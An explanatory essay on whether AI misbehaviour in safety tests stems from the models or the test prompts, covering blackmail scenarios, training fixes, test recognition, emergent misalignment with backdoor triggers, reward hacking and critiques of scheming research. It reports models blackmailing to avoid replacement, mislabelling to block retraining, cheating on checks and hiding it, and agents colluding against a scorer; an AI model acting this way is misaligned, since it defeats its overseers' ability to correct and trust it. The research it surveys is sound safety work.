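Making the scenario more ordinary nearly eliminated the blackmail, so it must have depended heavily on details of Anthropic's story. One such detail may have been that the model had nobody else to appeal to. Nostalgebraist suspected the rewrite had made this less clear. The resistance persisted after the same changes, so the contrived plot can't have been its only cause.

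Claude didn't resist in any of the ten responses after the clause was deleted, which suggests that the clause triggered the resistance in the ordinary scenario. If Claude had resisted half the time without the clause, ten responses in a row with no resistance would occur only about once in 1,000 tries. But ten responses are too few to show that the resistance had disappeared. Even if Claude still resisted 26 percent of the time, about one in 20 sets of ten responses would contain no resistance.

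The blackmail in the original scenario shows that the clause was not the only trigger. Either the clause or a sufficiently dramatic plot seems enough to make Claude Opus 4 resist its replacement. A researcher who had tested only the ordinary variant could have blamed one line of the prompt for all of the resistance.

All of these responses came from one model, so they show which parts of the prompt mattered but not whether the choice of model did. In Anthropic's figures, the prompt that led Claude Opus 4 to blackmail Johnson in 86 percent of runs never led GPT-4.1 to do so. The clause and the plot are therefore triggers whose effect depends on the model.

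A trigger this small is also easy to include by accident. The clause looks like ordinary advice to an AI agent, and nostalgebraist worried that a developer might write something similar without expecting harm. Mowshowitz expected people to give models such prompts constantly, because they want agents that pursue goals.

### Twenty-two models under different instructions

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* measured how a few lines of instructions affect blackmail by small models. Ministral 8B used blackmail in 18 percent of runs under the standard prompt, and in 68 percent when the prompt included three more lines stating that all strategies were acceptable. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B stayed at 0 percent under both prompts.

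In a 2026 follow-up, the testers collected about 7,000 responses from 22 models made by nine developers. They compared the standard prompt with up to four others. One added safety instructions, another added a notice that a compliance team would review the model's actions, and a third added a notice that no human would see them. The most permissive prompt explicitly allowed the model to use personal information about the people involved. The table shows blackmail rates for eight of the models, based on 100 runs for each prompt.

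| | Standard prompt | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 also had blackmail rates of 0 or 1 percent under every prompt, including the permissive one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never committed blackmail when given the same emails. The plot that critics had described as a script for blackmail therefore didn't determine the outcome.

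The effect of the prompt also depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same blackmail rate under the standard prompt, but safety instructions cut it by 85 percentage points in DeepSeek and by 14 in Gemini. Rewriting the system prompt can therefore prevent most of the blackmail for a company that uses DeepSeek V4 Flash, but not for one that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's own study had found a similar effect in Claude Opus 4, whose rate fell from 96 percent to 37 percent when it was directly instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage.

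A model can have a blackmail rate of zero for more than one reason. Qwen 2.5 7B never used blackmail, but it leaked confidential documents in 49 percent of runs of a corporate espionage scenario. The testers attribute the absence of blackmail to the model's inability to carry out the plan coherently. That can't explain why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are far more capable, also had rates of zero. Comparing newer models with older ones doesn't reveal the cause, because they differ in size, data, methods and much else.

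### Changing the training and keeping the scenario

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's attempts to find out where the blackmail came from and how to stop it. They began with three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude behave well was accidentally rewarding this kind of behavior.
2. The behavior was a side effect of other training, such as training to complete tasks.
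3. Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so Claude fell back on patterns it had learned in pre-training.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training used ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, such as an email account. What Claude learned from those chats apparently carried over poorly to settings where it could send email by itself. On this account, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with the behavior it had learned to expect from an AI in such a story.

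One test supporting this conclusion changed only the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI was called something other than Claude. A different name seems to have moved the model away from the character shaped by safety training. But it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name can explain only part of the behavior.

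The evidence against the other two hypotheses is uneven. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the research, describes putting a smaller model through a reduced form of post-training that focused on safety. Misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off, which counts against the idea that this training rewarded it. Kutasov and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning did not undo their improvements, but this training, too, aimed to make the model harmless. Neither experiment did much to test whether training for other skills had contributed to the misbehavior.

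The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. In one set, the model faced temptations similar to those in the tests and resisted them. For another, the researchers generated the answers with added instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training, much as Maiya and colleagues had removed the constitution from their prompts. These answers reached the same decisions but included more reasoning about ethics.

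| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Resisting them, with ethical reasoning | About 3% |

The first set contained about 10,000 examples of the model doing the right thing in situations much like the test, but it lowered the rate by only 7 percentage points. The examples with ethical reasoning worked far better, although the model made the same kind of decision in them. Increasing this data from about 29 million tokens to 85 million cut the rate to about 1 percent.

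A set of only 3 million tokens did just as well, even though it didn't resemble the tests. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The model itself never has to decide whether to misbehave. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, hardly less than with no further training.

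The researchers tested the pre-training explanation more directly by training a base model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories were not about blackmail. After the same short chat training, the model trained on this material used blackmail in 19 percent of runs, compared with 65 percent for a model that wasn't.

This result fits the idea that Claude had learned from fiction how a threatened AI behaves, but doesn't prove it. Good stories might reduce blackmail even if the tendency came from stories about human blackmailers, or from a general habit of using every detail a plot provides. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories made the difference.

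### Where this leaves the two explanations

The researchers changed the training but not the test scenarios, so the drop from 22 percent to 3 percent can't be due to the prompts. How often a model resorts to blackmail in this scenario depends on its weights, and training can change that rate a great deal. This is good evidence of a trained disposition triggered by a threat or a conflict over goals.

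The critics were also partly right, since Anthropic's own explanation now comes close to their argument that Claude was continuing a story. But the habit of continuing such stories with blackmail also came from training. Pre-training put it into the weights, and Anthropic's safety training failed to remove it. Developers pre-train their models on similar text, which may be why most of the 16 models in the original study shared the habit. The mistake was to infer that nothing about the model needed fixing because it was following a story.

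Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate of 96 percent doesn't show that Claude tends to blackmail people in ordinary use. No model blackmailed anyone in the control version of the test, and in 2025 Anthropic knew of no case outside tests.

Later Claude models have resorted to blackmail much less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in well under 1 percent of runs and that six other models never did: Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, and Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. There are two reasons to doubt that these models have simply lost the tendency.

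### Practice on similar scenarios

Anthropic trained two of the seven models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test. Their low rates could therefore reflect practice on one kind of problem. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike Sonnet's training.

The concern doesn't apply to the other five models in the same way, because Anthropic didn't train them on those scenarios. In the experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, training on the small set of advice also led to better results on a broader audit of misbehavior than training on the much larger sets of similar temptations. The improvement therefore can't come entirely from practice on one test, though only Anthropic has the training data needed to check its account.

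### Models that recognize the test

A model might also behave well because it recognizes the test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 recognized many tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". Anthropic declined to publish full results for blackmail and two related scenarios in its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* because Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was in a test. It reported nearly perfect behavior, with a handful of exceptions, but didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency. In the test of 22 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the blackmail scenario as a test.

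The study received wide coverage, and Anthropic warns that descriptions of it in pre-training text may have affected the results of its newer models.

The experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 are less vulnerable to this problem. Its pre-training ended before Anthropic published the study, so it can't have read about the scenario. It could still have guessed that it was in a test, as Claude Opus 4 often did when asked. But that could explain the results only if training on advice about users' dilemmas made such guesses more common, and there is no obvious reason why it would. In a sample of reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues published, a model trained on this advice considers blackmail and rejects it because the company's decision is legitimate, without mentioning a test. That is only one sample, and written reasoning can be misleading, so it would help to repeat the comparison in a scenario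 that models can't easily recognize.

Even if every zero among the later models occurred because the model recognized the test, the difference between them and Claude Opus 4 would still lie in the models, because the prompts were the same. But the tendency to use blackmail might only be masked, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass, and it could reappear in a situation that didn't look like a test. The zeros are therefore stronger evidence that the model matters than that the newer models are safe.

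Results from other scenarios give some reason for caution. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that newer models from several developers misbehaved in simulations that did not involve blackmail. In one experiment, Claude models had to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When Mythos Preview was told that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time. When it was told that transcripts with the opposite label would be used this way, the figure was 16.7 percent.

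Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the result is not a fair comparison with other companies' models. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels to 6.7 percent, mostly because the model declined to give a usable label. The wording of the task clearly mattered. But Mythos Preview is one of the models that never used blackmail in Anthropic's test, so its perfect score there did not mean it would follow instructions when it objected to the consequences.

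## What is missed when a conditional tendency is dismissed

A low rate of misbehavior in tests can mean that a model lacks the tendency to misbehave, or that the tests never included what triggers it. With a commercial model, outsiders usually can't tell which. Researchers can find out with models they have trained themselves, because they know what the training contained.

### Flawed code and a planted trigger

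Dubiński and colleagues' work with flawed code followed an earlier experiment by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws that it never mentioned. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, such as recommending that AI rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this spread from narrow training to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

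The tendency didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code. As Marks and colleagues' account would suggest, it also didn't appear when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a class on security. So neither fine-tuning on code nor the flaws themselves were enough to cause it.

In another version, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the user's message contained a short tag, and secure code otherwise. About half of the model's answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned when the tag was present, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent when it was absent. A tester who didn't know the tag would probably have called this model safe. As in Dubiński and colleagues' models, the misaligned answers required both the trigger and the training.

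Later work found that the misconduct is broad but varies a lot from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answer will be afterward. The triggers therefore seem to depend partly on what the model had already learned, so the new training data alone may not reveal them. The researchers also tried different learning schedules to see if a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less broad misconduct, but found no strong example.

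### Three characters under a switch

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models on bad characters directly, whereas the flawed code only hinted at one. They had GPT-5 answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, or a "hallucinating" one that confidently makes things up. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on these answers, using 6,000 per character in each subject.

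Models trained on one subject also showed the character in the other two. Sycophancy and fabrication carried over strongly, malice less so. The evil models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become worse at answering questions.

For comparison, the researchers trained models on wrong advice that had no particular character. These models scored near zero for misalignment, partly because the scoring counted only clear intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. But the result also suggests that errors in training data don't always produce broad misconduct, at least in models of this size.

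Su and colleagues then trained some models to answer in character only when a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", came before the question. Each model was trained on 500 examples with the trigger and in-character answers, and 500 with the same questions but no trigger and normal answers. Without the trigger, the models' answers showed almost no trace of the character.

The researchers also tested whether a prompt that suited the evil character would get the models to help with 100 malicious requests. The table shows the results for the original models, those trained to be evil throughout, and those trained with a switch.

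| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model: gave usable help | 1% | 0% |
| Evil model: gave usable help | 76% | 81% |
| Model with switch, trigger present: gave usable help | 89% | 95% |
| Model with switch, no trigger: refused | 95% | 97% |

The prompt had almost no effect on the original models, so blaming it for the evil models' answers would be the reverse attribution error. In Lu and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, by contrast, persona prompts led unmodified models to give harmful answers most of the time.

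Su and colleagues deliberately trained these characters into the models, using openly malicious data. Their results show that a tendency can stay hidden from ordinary tests, but not how often commercial models have hidden tendencies.

### The same scenarios for 20 models

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on commercial models, but they can give many of those models the same test. The security startup Gray Swan did this for reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task as intended. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives, for each of 20 models, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a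 shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

This spread shows that the scenarios do not force a model to cheat. One badly worded scenario cannot explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's score either. Its average of 62.8 percent over 25 scenarios means that its rates add up to 1,570 percentage points. No scenario can contribute more than 100, so the model must have cheated in at least 16 of them. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates add up to only 20 points, which could come from a single scenario in which it cheated a fifth of the time.

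Small gaps between models mean much less. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its rank among the best models is uncertain.

It is unclear from the spread which part of training caused it. Google's own models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so the company that made a model explains little of the difference. A less capable model may also cheat more because it can't finish the task honestly. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests had cheated without being prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7, from 475 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's conclusion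 that training techniques, and not just raw capability, substantially shape cheating.

A low score also doesn't show that a model is well behaved in general. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of resistance to hidden instructions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn them in training, but a model might still detect that it is being tested.

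The agents' circumstances can matter a great deal too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. Testing agents alone would miss most of this cheating. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer, according to Faisal, and some of the benchmark's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

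*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that such a model will cause trouble where the stakes are higher. Some evidence supports this view, since Faisal mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. But the psychologists' experience with honesty in schoolchildren is a reason for caution about inferring more from cheating than the tests measured.

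### What a clean test leaves possible

Even a perfect score leaves room for a harmful tendency. If a model fails at a rate p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, testers usually set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

With 300 clean runs, p is about 1 percent. The table shows what this means for a model that people use 10 million times.

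| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Incidents in 10 million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, or zero. But a model that fails 0.1 percent of the time has about a 74 percent chance of passing a 300-run test, and would still cause about 10,000 failures in 10 million runs.

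These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose that 300 clean runs consist of 12 repeats of each of 25 scenarios. The sample size for estimating how many *kinds* of situation lead the model to fail is 25, not 300. Even if those 25 were chosen at random, the model could fail in about 11 percent of other situations. Test scenarios are rarely a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

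Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the model misbehaves in half of those. The overall rate is then 0.005 percent, or 500 incidents in 10 million conversations. A test of 300 random conversations has only a 3 percent chance of including the trigger, but a tester who knows the trigger has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing the misbehavior within ten tries. Discarding a bad result because it came from an unusual prompt is therefore a serious mistake, since that prompt may be the test's most useful finding.

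### The case that the tendencies are not there

Testers who search hard enough for bad behavior may also report tendencies that models don't have. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) make this criticism of studies of "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

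The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Many researchers thought that apes were about to master language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs systematically. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated pleas for an orange. The apes might have signed almost at random until they got what they wanted, and few researchers had tested that explanation.

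Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in research on AI, including a reliance on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied about being blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

They also object to missing controls. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This doesn't rule out the dull explanation that models follow instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. (Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 did cheat, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games.)

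Critics argue that a result is often alarming because of its cover story. A model told to finish its work at all costs and also to shut itself down may waver between the two instructions. It might waver in the same way if told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity. They also cite the blackmail scenario, because it closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal.

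Summerfield and colleagues' last complaint is about loaded descriptions, such as models that "understand that they are scheming". An actor who plays a gangster on stage doesn't become likely to commit crimes at home, and they think the same caution should apply to a model that can play many roles. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they don't claim that it is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

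When GPT-6 Astra was told that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess, it used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, thought that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that excluded outside help, and Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 45 percent. But the drop is far too large to be chance, so much of the apparent cheating came from an ambiguous instruction. The failure to disclose the engine is harder to explain this way.

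### Controls that can answer the objections

Each complaint offers another explanation of the results, and researchers can test most of these explanations.

Following up an anecdote about a model's behavior means counting how often the behavior occurs in a known number of attempts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving and rates 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many other runs went well, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. They can still suggest triggers for others to test.

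Counting how often a model misbehaves requires a reliable way to recognize misbehavior. Suppose a model cheats in 0.1 percent of runs, and an automated judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs. In 100,000 runs, it will flag 100 real cases and 999 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its flags will be right. The rarer the tendency, the more easily a small error rate in the judge can make it seem that a model has one. It helps to have people check the flagged runs. It also helps to build detectable shortcuts into the tasks, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does, so that software can identify cheating without a judge.

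Researchers can test whether a behavior is mere obedience by forbidding it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0 percent under the ordinary prompt to 8.5 percent under the strictest, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt than under the ordinary one. The prompt clearly mattered, but obedience can't explain cheating that the instructions prohibit. Summerfield and colleagues had argued that a capable but fully compliant model is less worrying because people can tell it what to do, but these models were evidently not fully compliant.

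None of the other 14 models passed a task by cheating under the strictest prompt, but each was tested on only 23 tasks, so a rate of up to 12 percent remains plausible for any one of them.

Testing a contrived scenario on many models shows whether the plot determines what a model does, as the spread in Gray Swan's results illustrates. Such a spread weakens Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor. If 20 actors get the same script and only some of them rob the theater, the script doesn't fully explain the robberies. A harmless scenario with the same structure, like the one about desserts, would show whether the model is reacting to the threat or just to conflicting instructions.

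When researchers control the training, they can compare models that learned from nearly identical data. Betley and colleagues did this by also training models on secure code and on code whose flaws the user had requested. Summerfield and colleagues single out that paper for its careful tests of when a harmful behavior generalizes. Their criticism therefore doesn't count against every trained tendency, and the best-controlled experiments on emergent misalignment meet the standard they set.

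### Acting on a test result

Developers have to act before every control has been run. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that safety evaluations help developers decide whether a model is ready to release and which safeguards it needs, but that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to make a model misbehave.

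In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. The decision makes sense only if OpenAI attributed these results to the model, because if it had attributed them to the test prompts, it could have rewritten the prompts and kept to its schedule.

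If a company wrongly attributes a tendency to a model and acts on it, users wait longer for a useful model, and researchers spend time on a tendency that doesn't exist. Retraining can also make the model worse. If OpenAI had responded to the chess result by training Astra to avoid chess engines, when a clearer instruction would have been enough, the model might have become less likely to use tools even when users wanted it to. Summerfield and colleagues add that weak claims harm the credibility of safety research as a whole.

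They also warn against lowering the standard of evidence because the possible consequences are catastrophic. That is right about the estimate of how likely a tendency is, but the decision can still take the consequences into account. Let p be the probability that the tendency is real, L the loss from releasing a model that has it, and D the cost of delay. Holding the model back is then the better choice if

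p × L > D

If a real tendency would cause 20 times the loss that a delay would, a company should hold the model back whenever p, the probability that the tendency is real, is above 5 percent, even if it believes the tendency is probably not real. The figure of 20 is invented, and p should be estimated from the controls, not from how frightening the scenario is.

D may have been fairly small for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The newer model's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's test doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra had the tendencies OpenAI feared.
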